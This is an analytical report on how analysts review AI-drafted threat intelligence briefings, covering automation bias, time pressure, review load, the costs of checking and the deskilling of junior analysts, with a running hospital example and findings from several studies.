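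The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage. This is possible, but they did not test it by giving only some cadets the training. The groups also differed in other ways. Cadets averaged 77 per cent in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the comparison group, and adjusting for five practice rounds may not remove the whole difference in skill. The cadets took the survey in 2025, after three years of public experience with chatbots, while the comparison group took it in 2022.

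Kahn and colleagues' finding on algorithm aversion is harder to accept. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds analysed, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. They say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which makes about 524 rounds with advice. Since the advice was randomly right half the time, the AI should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those rounds, but the analysis contains 516.

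The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly at first and kept her answer after the AI agreed would count as rejecting correct advice, and the 45 per cent figure would be weak evidence of aversion.

### Which explanations have researchers tested?

The evidence on language models and the evidence on labels conflict less than they seem to, because Pekaric and colleagues had no group with a human adviser. A person may prefer a human expert to an AI and still follow the AI's mistakes when no human expert is available. The hospital analyst could be in this position at six in the evening, when she can't call A. Milliband and may have only the model's draft.

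The best-tested explanation is how competent the adviser is said to be. Horowitz and Kahn found that people preferred the human when both advisers sounded highly competent. The students' advisers both did, which could explain some of their reluctance to follow HackHunter. But the cadets and their comparison group showed no such preference, so the explanation does not fit every result.

People may also be more willing to accept AI advice when they believe humans helped produce it. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe an experiment by Whyte in which military professionals and workshop participants received algorithmic intelligence in a cyber-conflict scenario. They were averse to it unless they believed that humans were in the loop, even though the information was identical. This could affect later stages of review in a CTI team. By the time the hospital's team lead receives the Tin Lantern draft,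 an analyst has approved it, so the lead may read it as human work even if the analyst changed almost nothing.

Deference may also depend on whether people already have their own answer. *Measurement in AI Policy* summarises experiments in which laypeople's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. In the aircraft task, everyone answered before receiving advice, so the cadets' low rates may underestimate how readily the hospital analyst, who sees the draft before forming an answer, would accept it.

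Stated trust again predicted behaviour poorly. Participants rated HackHunter and Milliband as equally biased but disagreed with HackHunter more. The cadets followed the AI's wrong advice less often than the comparison group did, although the two groups' overall trust scores were nearly the same and the cadets were more likely to call AI exciting.

The experiments with labels provide much less evidence about the effect of a persuasive text. HackHunter supplied a rating of "medium" or "high", and the aircraft adviser supplied an identification. The Tin Lantern draft contains an argument, a citation and professional wording. An analyst who distrusts AI may become less wary when she sees a real report cited beside the claim. Rewriting a paragraph also takes more effort than changing a rating.

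There is some evidence that text can deceive experts. Van Gerwen and colleagues cite work by Ranade and others in which cybersecurity experts considered machine-generated fake threat intelligence as true as authentic reports. That result doesn't show what the experts would have done if they had known a machine wrote it. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the advice's form, researchers would need to vary both, giving some analysts a bare judgment about Tin Lantern and others a full draft that reaches the same judgment. None of the experiments described here did this.

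Source labels can influence intelligence staff even when no AI is involved. In an experiment by Pedersen and Jansen, also described by van Gerwen and colleagues, intelligence students and professionals gave more weight to secret information than to open sources. The effect disappeared when the problems were simpler. An AI label may likewise have more influence when an analyst cannot judge the content herself, but the researchers in these studies did not test that with threat briefings.

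The effect of long use is also unclear. The students rated eight advisories in at most two hours, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey. Participants in the aircraft task got no feedback after the practice rounds that could have shown them that even the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong half the time. An analyst who uses the same system for months may see it make mistakes and become wary, or see it succeed so often that she stops checking its work. The study of the university SOC covered three months of tickets, but it had no human adviser to compare with the Companion.

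## Why do flawed drafts pass review under time pressure?

Flawed drafts pass review under time pressure because reviewers often have more claims than they have time to check, and because a finished, well-written draft makes each check seem less necessary. In experiments with laypeople, a deadline increased reliance on wrong AI advice, at least when the advice came first. At one software company, reviews became less thorough as AI-assisted output grew. No study found so far has varied deadlines for threat intelligence analysts, so nobody knows how many more errors they miss when short of time.

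### When is a claim worth checking?

A check takes time whether or not the claim turns out to be false, so even a careful analyst has to choose what to verify. A simple rule is that checking pays when:

p × q × L > c

Checking a claim reduces the expected loss when p × q × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the claim is false, q is the chance that a check would reveal a false claim, L is the loss if the false claim goes out, and c is the loss from the time spent checking. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is c + p × (1 − q) × L, because the check can miss an error. The rule assumes that corrections take no extra time and that a check never leads the analyst to reject a true claim.

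Suppose the hospital draft also lists the versions of the gateway software that have the flaw. (All the numbers are invented.) There is a 2 per cent chance that the list is wrong and an 80 per cent chance that a check would reveal the error. A wrong list would waste 300 minutes of staff time, and checking it takes four minutes. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.8 × 300, or 4.8 minutes, so the check is worth making. If the chance of error is only 1 per cent, the expected saving falls to 2.4 minutes, which is less than the check takes.

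The break-even point is an error rate of about 1.7 per cent. Nobody can tell from reading a draft whether claims of this kind are wrong 1 per cent or 2 per cent of the time, so a team that keeps no record of past errors has to guess whether the rate is above or below the break-even point.

It is easier to decide whether to check other claims. If the draft is wrong that patching will close the attackers' route, the hospital may suffer a second break-in. Even if that would create only 6,000 minutes of work and the chance of error is 1 per cent, a check with the same 80 per cent chance of catching the error would save 48 minutes on average. The rule therefore justifies leaving some claims unchecked. An analyst who does so openly is not rubber-stamping, because she does not claim to have made checks that she skipped.

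A deadline mainly raises c, the value of the time a check takes, and doesn't make the claim any more likely to be true. When the analyst is behind, four minutes spent checking the software versions are four minutes taken from other work. If that work is twice as valuable as usual, the check takes time worth eight ordinary minutes, and she should skip it even at a 2 per cent error rate.

### Two hundred claims in one shift

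The rule applies to one claim at a time, but an analyst may have more worthwhile checks than she has time to make. Suppose she receives eight AI drafts in a day, each with 25 claims that take an average of three minutes to check. Checking all 200 claims would take 600 minutes, and her shift lasts 480. Even if she did nothing else, she would leave 40 unchecked. If meetings and her own writing take half the shift, she can check only 80. She should then start with the claims that offer the largest expected benefit per minute, which may mean skipping checks that would be worth making on a quieter day.

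When people wrote every briefing, writing time limited how many could reach a reviewer. Using a model to write drafts removes much of that limit without adding reviewers.

Software developers have already met this problem. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of these pull requests, submitted by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

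The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent of changes, while approvals without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. A reviewer may read the code and still approve it silently, since a sound change may need no comment. Even so, the typical reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give.

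Human review apparently declined because there was too much to review, and deference to AI does not explain the decline well. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes the company had labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to receive human review. They also drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval. Company policy accounted for some of the decline too. AI tools reviewed about 84 per cent of changes by the end of the period, up from 19 per cent, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically.

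It is less clear whether the code got worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps the missing reviews would have found little, in which case skipping them would have followed the checking rule. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they could not rule out a slower one. They warn that their measures miss some defects and incidents, as well as code that is hard to maintain.

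Studies of open-source software give mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, while the opposite was true for work done without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for much of the gap, and a team that checks only its average review rate could fail to notice that one person's work is not being reviewed.

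Developers also have safeguards that threat analysts lack. They can run a program, test it automatically and often reverse a bad change in minutes. Analysts have no equivalent test to detect that a briefing blames the wrong group, and withdrawing it a week later does not undo decisions its readers have already made. The software company's records are good evidence that review can become less thorough when output grows faster than the number of reviewers, but weak evidence of how many more false claims would reach readers of threat briefings as a result.

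### Anchoring when time is short

Time limits affect how well analysts check a draft, as well as how many checks they make. People who start from a suggested answer tend to adjust away from it gradually, which takes mental effort, and under time pressure they may stop too soon. Suppose the hospital analyst reads that Tin Lantern's loader is on public sale and changes the draft's "high confidence" to "moderate". Had she started from Corvane's report, she might have written "low". Her edit may only show how far she had moved from the draft's rating before she had to go on to the next draft, even though it looks like independent judgment. This effect, called anchoring, lowers q in the checking rule, because someone who expects the source to support a claim is less likely to notice that it does not.

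In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of a deadline directly. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens according to a set of rules. One group worked without AI, a second saw an AI recommendation with an explanation before answering, a third saw it after giving a first answer, and a fourth got a random mixture of these arrangements. Time pressure came from two on-screen timers, one for the whole session and one for each puzzle.

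In the clearer of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without the timers. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first were quicker and relied more on wrong advice than the other groups. These differences did not appear without time pressure. Seeing the recommendation first resembles the usual review of an AI draft, in which the analyst also sees the conclusion first. But the experiment had eight combinations of timing and assistance, so each group had only about 40 people. A puzzle whose rules fit on the screen is also much easier to verify than an attribution.

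The other experiment, in which 159 people worked with and without timers in alternate five-minute blocks, gave mixed results. Time pressure changed the behaviour of people who had not experienced it before, and they kept behaving much the same way after the timers disappeared. If analysts react this way, the shortcuts they learn during a busy week could outlast it. However, the session took only about 20 minutes, so the participants may simply have settled on a method that suited the puzzles.

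In both experiments, people who relied too much on the AI in the first half tended to do so in the second half too. How many errors a team catches may therefore depend partly on who reviews the drafts. The researchers found only marginal links between this tendency and personality, so a personality test would be a poor way to choose reviewers.

Swaroop and colleagues summarise earlier experiments that do not all agree. Rastogi and others found that giving people more time reduced anchoring on an AI's recommendation. Cao and others studied people who answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Under time pressure, these people relied on the advice sometimes more and sometimes less, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. The case for expecting a deadline to increase reliance on AI is strongest when people see its advice before answering.

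Intelligence analysts can resist anchoring with structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures that limit mental shortcuts and biases. In *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, Dimyanoglu (2026) calls these techniques essential for accurate work on problems such as attribution. But they require trained people to work through the problem as a group and take a very long time, so they are an obvious thing to skip when a deadline is close. Dimyanoglu built a team of AI analysts as a weekend project, and the answer given in the post's full title is "Apparently Not". One practitioner's weekend project is weak evidence about what purpose-built systems can do, but it is a reason not to assume that the model has already done the slow part of the analysis.

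### Fluent prose as a sign of quality

Typos and clumsy sentences used to give a reviewer some warning that the writer had been careless or rushed. An AI draft usually lacks these signs even when its content is wrong. A hurried reviewer may then underestimate the chance that a claim is false and skip a check that she would have made on a messier draft.

Cisco's Talos Incident Response team tested language models on writing technical reports. Given raw notes, the models produced polished text that often contained significant inaccuracies and odd conclusions. The team then wrote narrower prompts, with fixed templates and specified sources, and used them to draft a report on a tabletop exercise, in which an organisation's staff talk through a made-up security incident. A person wrote about 10 per cent of the report and edited the rest.

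The report went through the company's usual quality review, and the reviewers did not know that AI had written most of it. A colleague, a professional editor and a manager all praised it, and the colleague remarked that it had far fewer typos and grammatical errors than the average report. Their praise does not show that they missed errors, because the team considered the report highly accurate and had not planted any. But the small number of typos was not evidence that the content was true, since a version with a false recommendation could have had just as few.

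The team also described the faults that reviewers would have to catch. When someone edited several reports in one session, material from one leaked into another, even after the user had deleted the first report's notes from the project. In a threat briefing, a detail from another victim's case could look as if it belonged. Some recommendations were irrelevant, repeated others or gave the reader nothing practical to do. Models could also reach different conclusions from the same data, for example recommending a password reset for the whole organisation in one run and for selected accounts in the next. A reviewer who sees only one run cannot tell that the recommendation depended partly on chance.

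A second pass by a model could not replace an editor. The team's separate proofreading prompt found misspellings well, but it missed real grammatical errors and reported others that did not exist. Its overall success rate was below 50 per cent, and repeated runs on the same text gave different results. The team called Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most effective model as of late 2025, though newer models may do better.

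Based on testing, Cisco predicts that the method will halve drafting time, including human editing. But the team chose a kind of report that its author could verify at a glance, and avoided forensic reports because their timestamps and file paths are hard to check by hand. Threat briefings are also hard to check by hand, so checking could easily use up much of the time saved on drafting.

### When errors are rare

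An analyst who has approved 40 sound drafts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be sound. This expectation can reduce the number of errors she catches even if her attention never slips. Analyst A, who caught 30 per cent of flawed drafts, had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.12. In the basic version of signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants as many correct decisions as possible should set her criterion for rejecting a draft at:

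best criterion = ln(sound drafts ÷ flawed drafts) ÷ d′

When 20 per cent of drafts are flawed, the best criterion for A is about 1.24, close to the 1.08 she used, and she would catch about 25 per cent of the flawed drafts. When only 2 per cent are flawed, the best criterion rises to about 3.47. She would then approve almost every draft and be right 98 per cent of the time, but she would catch only about one flawed draft in 560.

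This calculation treats a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad. If a missed error is 49 times worse, that offsets the rarity of flawed drafts at the 2 per cent rate, and the best criterion is zero. A would then catch about 71 per cent of the flawed drafts, but she would also send back about 29 per cent of the sound ones. A team on a deadline will notice those delays every day, but it may never learn about an error that got through. Over time, the pressure will probably push the reviewer towards approval.

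Reviewers' attention can also decline, which is a different problem because it reduces their ability to tell flawed drafts from sound ones as well as their willingness to reject drafts. The SOC manager who told Thurner and colleagues that reviews would gradually lapse was predicting this decline and did not report having seen it.

The experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, with 2,784 participants, tested whether a few good early results are enough to make reviewers careless. Half the participants saw three correct AI suggestions at the start, and the other half saw three wrong ones. The difference had no meaningful effect on how they handled the next seven, which counts against the idea. However, four of those seven suggestions were wrong, so errors were never rare, and the task had only ten items. The experiment could not show what happens to an analyst who meets one serious error in a month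 of otherwise good drafts.

### The reviewer's effort and other people's losses

The same experiment tested what happens when rejecting a suggestion takes more work. When participants marked a greenhouse gas figure as wrong, only half of them also had to enter the correct one.

The people who had to supply a figure made fewer corrections and let more of the AI's errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68 per cent, against 66 for the others, and the difference was not significant after allowing for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject any figure, right or wrong. In a table of emissions, the two kinds of mistake may do roughly equal harm. In a threat briefing, letting a false attribution through is usually worse than querying a true one, so the same reluctance would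 do more harm.

An analyst who rejects a sentence in a draft normally has to write a better one. To replace "Tin Lantern carried out both intrusions", she must decide what the evidence supports, which takes much longer than copying a number from a table. If the effect in the experiment grows with effort, it will be larger for briefings, but the experiment tested only one small amount of extra effort and so couldn't measure whether it grows.

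The kind of error also made a large difference. Participants caught 82 per cent of figures with a mistyped or invented value and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Only 21 per cent of participants correctly judged a correct suggestion that also required specialist knowledge, so difficult material led them to misjudge correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. The hospital draft's main fault resembles the errors that required understanding the rules, because a reviewer can't expose it just by finding the name Tin Lantern in Corvane's report.

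Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. They may have become less careful, but they may also have become faster with practice. Everyone saw the same three tables first, so those tables could also simply have taken longer to check. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), which suggests that they did not often look more closely when a suggestion was wrong. The participants were online workers, most without specialist knowledge, and no group did the task without AI suggestions. They may therefore have missed some errors because the tables were difficult, not because they deferred to the AI.

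Half the participants could earn an extra £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10 per cent, but this bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure. The sum was small and most people could not expect to win it, so the result does not show that incentives at work are useless. Participants may also have already been trying as hard as they could.

In a CTI team, incentives can discourage worthwhile checks. The analyst spends her own time on a check, but most of the loss from a false claim falls on the people who act on the briefing. Suppose that a wrong list of software versions wastes 300 minutes of the hospital group's time, including 60 minutes the analyst spends writing a correction. If she counts only her own time, the benefit of checking is 0.02 × 0.8 × 60, or about one minute, and the check takes four. The check would be worthwhile for the hospital group but not for her. She may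 also care about the hospital group's losses, as most professionals would. But a manager who counts the briefings she releases and not the checks she makes will reward her for skipping checks. At the software company, the official measure was the number of completed changes, which reflected the rise in output but not the decline in human review.

### Would more time solve the problem?

More time would allow more checks, but it may help less than expected if the analyst started with the model's answer. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents that differed in relevance, trustworthiness and point of view, and asked each person to make a decision on a civic question and defend it in an essay. They randomly assigned each person 10 or 30 minutes, and access to a chatbot for the first third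 of that time, the last third, all of it or none.

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, people who began alone did better. They also remembered more of the documents. Extra time substantially improved the work of people who began alone but did little for the others. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so those ratings would have been a poor way to tell who had done well.

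This task is closer to threat intelligence than the puzzles or emissions tables, in that participants had to weigh conflicting sources of uneven quality. But they asked a chatbot for help and wrote their own essays, whereas the hospital analyst receives a finished text. The study also cannot show how many false statements people accepted, because the researchers scored the essays' arguments and did not plant errors in the chatbot's answers.

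The results suggest that AI drafts can sometimes help under time pressure. If the head of IT needs an answer in ten minutes, the analyst may well write a better briefing with the draft than without it, even if she misses some of its errors. If she has the whole afternoon, the draft could make her briefing worse than one she wrote alone. In that case, an extra hour might improve the briefing little unless she spent it on Corvane's report before opening the draft.

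## Do junior analysts lose writing and sourcing skills?

Nobody has measured whether reviewing AI drafts harms junior threat analysts' writing and sourcing skills. The nearest experiment, on programmers, suggests that people who hand unfamiliar work to AI learn less from it. The stronger worry is therefore that juniors never acquire these skills, rather than that they lose them. Evidence that experienced professionals lose skills comes mainly from one study of doctors, and a later trial did not find the same effect.

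People often confuse losing a skill, never learning it, and trading it for another. If a senior analyst at the hospital group has written briefings for ten years, then writes worse after a year of reviewing AI drafts, she has been deskilled, and practice might bring the skill back. If a new colleague who has only ever reviewed drafts can't write a sound briefing, he needs teaching. Or perhaps both write less well but have become better at checking drafts, which is now most of their job. At the end of the year, the two might do equally badly on a test of unaided writing, and only an earlier test could show that she had declined and he had never learned.

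### What an analyst practises by drafting

Suppose the new colleague has to write the sentence about who attacked the clinics. He has four articles that name Tin Lantern, but when he follows their links, he finds that all four repeat Corvane's report, so he has only one source. He then tries to explain how the intruders got into the second clinic, and can't finish the sentence until he finds the stolen password in Corvane's appendix. Choosing between "likely" and "roughly even chance" makes him ask who else could have bought the loader.

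A junior analyst reviewing an AI draft would see an answer to each of these problems before he knew there was a problem. He could still get much the same practice by following every citation, and a careless writer could avoid that practice by copying from a single article. But an analyst writing from sources at least runs into the missing facts, which a fluent draft can hide.

Writing can also help analysts check an investigation that seems complete. In Kramer and colleagues' study of incident summaries at Google, one analyst said that writing "forces me to zoom out of the details of a case". It helped the analyst verify that they had answered all the original questions, followed each lead far enough and reached a coherent account. It also helped them explain the case weeks or months later.

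This is one person's view, and it concerns checking more than learning. Still, a junior who checks his work this way gets repeated practice at noticing what is missing, which seeded errors or a list of citations would not quite give him. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the industry may want analysts to keep doing this thinking even if models could write the summaries. Google also uses the summaries to teach other analysts about new threats and good practice, so an error that gets through review could mislead a learner who never saw the original case.

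### Swimlane's survey of 500 security staff

In August and September 2026, Swimlane surveyed 500 security professionals and leaders in the United States and Britain, all at organisations that use AI. TechCentral.ie reports that 62 per cent said AI was helping them develop their cybersecurity skills, while 24 per cent said it was limiting them. Swimlane has an interest in the first figure because it markets AI agents that it says will take over analysts' cognitive load (Swimlane, 2026).

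Both groups may be describing their own experience accurately. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 43 per cent of respondents spent less time on repetitive work and more on broader responsibilities. An experienced analyst may well learn from that change because she already knows the routine work, but a junior analyst may still need the practice. Swimlane's chief executive, Cody Cornell, says routine work has been one of the ways analysts learn the fundamentals, so employers will have to rethink training as they automate it. His remark carries some weight because it is awkward for a company that sells automation. But neither publication gives separate figures for junior staff, so it is unclear from the published results whether they made up most of the 24 per cent.

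Job satisfaction did not indicate whether people were learning. It had improved for 92 per cent of those who said AI helped their skills and 91 per cent of those who said it limited them. A manager who asks only whether staff like the tools will therefore get much the same answer from both groups, and Swimlane sensibly recommends measuring skill growth separately.

Forty-seven per cent of respondents expected AI to make it harder to start a career in the profession, with 37 per cent expecting higher requirements for entry-level jobs and 10 per cent expecting juniors to have fewer opportunities to gain experience. Another 41 per cent expected new specialist roles in overseeing and validating AI, and only 1 per cent expected the career path to stay largely the same.

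*SOC staffers generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* (Geller, 2026) overstates these answers when its summary describes AI as "likely to eliminate some entry-level SOC roles". Respondents' predictions can't establish that, and employers can raise their requirements without cutting jobs. The answer chosen by 10 per cent comes closest to the worry that juniors will never acquire the skills, though people who chose another answer may have shared that worry.

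The survey measured people's beliefs about their skills, and these beliefs can fail to reflect a real effect, as self-ratings did in the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues.

### Programmers who learned a new tool with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 professional and freelance programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

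The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). The paper calls this 17 per cent, although 4.15 is closer to 15 per cent of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI models, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so the company had no obvious reason to want this result.

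The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had met a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught the programmers the concepts. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because the experiment did not vary the number of errors. If they are right, analysts learn from drafting mainly by making and correcting mistakes. For example, an analyst who writes that patching will close the attackers' route, and then finds the appendix that contradicts it, may remember to look for such details next time.

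People used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns:

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or verify code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
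| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who generated code and then asked questions about it otherwise worked in nearly the same way as those who delegated everything. A junior analyst who gets an AI draft and then asks where each judgment came from might likewise learn a good deal. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. If so, telling the others to ask questions would help less than the table suggests.

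Programmers who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it. Typing the code apparently taught them little, so having junior analysts polish the wording of AI drafts may be a poor substitute for having them write.

The experiment has limits as a guide to threat intelligence. It lasted about an hour and the quiz came immediately afterwards, so it does not show how large the gap would be after a year. The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years, whereas a new threat analyst may be learning the whole job. Shen and Tamkin also had no group that got help from a person. A busy senior colleague might rewrite the junior's sentence about Tin Lantern without explaining why, and the junior would learn no more from that than from a model.

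Shen and Tamkin summarise work by Wu and others in which generative AI improved people's immediate results on writing tasks, such as a performance review or a welcoming email, but the improvement did not persist when they later worked alone. These tasks are closer to drafting a briefing than programming is. However, the finding does not show that people's writing skills declined, and writing a welcoming email does not involve tracing sources.

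*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) tracked competitive programmers over a much longer period. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website that doesn't enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead. Two programmers could produce the same work with AI and still differ in skill. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other differences between the two kinds of user, but it shows why a team shouldn't judge a junior's skill by the briefings he files with AI help.

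### When AI seems to help beginners learn

In the best-known study in AI's favour, *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that call-centre workers resolved 15 per cent more issues on average with an AI assistant. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained most. Shen and Tamkin note the same pattern in studies of consulting, legal questions and writing.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that workers who had been using an AI assistant still performed better during outages, when it made no suggestions, than they had before it was introduced. This is evidence that people can learn from AI advice while doing their jobs. Higher output with the assistant running would not by itself show learning, because the assistant may simply be supplying the answers.

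Results from support work may not carry over well to threat intelligence. A support worker handles similar problems many times and often finds out within minutes whether the advice worked. The hospital's junior analyst may never find out whether Tin Lantern attacked the clinics. He could learn from a well-organised AI draft how to lay out a briefing, which is useful. But he could also learn from it that one sighting of a tool justifies "high confidence", and nothing in his daily work would show him that this is wrong.

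Software developers also say they learn with AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) analysed answers from 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. Work previously beyond their reach made up 36.9 per cent of the results, and developers described learning new skills along the way. But someone who can do a task only with AI has not necessarily gained the skill. Choudhuri also observes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so the developer has to judge it. Junior threat intelligence analysts have not yet learned to make that judgement.

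### Doctors who worked without the AI again

The main evidence that experts lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, where some hospitals use AI to mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before an AI system arrived and the three months after. Nineteen doctors carried out 1,443 examinations. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent, a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All the doctors had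 done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News in an article on The Hospitalist's site, so they had certainly already learned the skill.

The comparison was not randomised, however. The review lists changes over time, seasonal differences and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

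A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often each doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
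|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies may both be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when the researchers measured their work on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling could fade once people go back to working without AI. Most CTI teams would be in the Polish situation, with analysts who review AI drafts on most days and write a briefing themselves when the system is down or the material is too sensitive for it. If the effect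 is real, it could appear in the briefings they write themselves.

The Norwegian result offers only limited reassurance about junior analysts. The less experienced doctors did their first examinations an average of about seven months after they joined the trial, and their last ones at about 24 months. Doctors early in their careers might improve over that time even without AI. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether AI held back some of that improvement. The result is also imprecise, because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The confidence interval runs from a 21 per cent fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 34 per cent rise.

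Spotting a growth on a screen is a quick visual skill, while tracing an attribution is slow work with documents, so neither result is a good basis for estimating how much skill analysts might lose. The colonoscopy system only marks places to look at, and the doctor still performs the whole examination. A model that writes the briefing takes over much more of the analyst's practice, so any loss of skill could be larger.

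### If checking becomes the main job

A team might accept weaker writing if its analysts became better at checking. Other office work shows signs of such a shift. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). People reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI, and much of the thinking they still did went into verifying its output and fitting it into their own work. Reported critical thinking was lower among those with more confidence in the AI and higher among those with more confidence in their own abilities.

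As Shen and Tamkin point out, surveys like this can't show what caused what. People may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought anyway, and less effort is a benefit if it comes from skipping tedious work. The survey also didn't test anyone's skills. But its findings about confidence are a reason for concern about junior analysts, who have the least experience to support confidence in their own judgment.

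SOCs are already giving junior staff this kind of work. Strike48, a security startup, polled 534 security and IT leaders in Britain, Canada and the United States. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, 42 per cent were retraining their most junior analysts to supervise AI agents, 38 per cent were moving them into investigation, and 30 per cent were adding entry-level analysts. The SANS Institute is more pessimistic, saying that employers hire experienced people to meet immediate needs instead of developing juniors. Both accounts could be true of different employers, and neither is specific to threat intelligence.

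Retraining juniors as supervisors assumes that they can learn to check work they have never done. The programming experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since checking depends on finding errors, and that is where the AI group fell furthest behind the others. An analyst who has never tried to attribute an attack may not know that criminals sell their tools to one another, and would then see nothing wrong with the Tin Lantern sentence. The evidence doesn't settle the question, though, because no one in the experiment spent months practising how to check AI output. People might become good at it without ever writing much themselves.

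### What a year-long study would have to measure

Records of ordinary work can't show whether junior analysts are losing writing and sourcing skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that data on AI use mainly show people applying skills they already have, while new skill shows up in what they can later do without the tool. Draft reuse, edit distance and turnaround time all have this weakness, because a junior who has learned a lot and one who has learned nothing can file the same briefing if the AI's draft is good enough.

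A useful study would randomly assign new threat analysts to spend their first year either reviewing AI drafts or writing from sources. Both groups would take the same tests without AI before they started and again after three, six and twelve months, with new material of similar difficulty each time.

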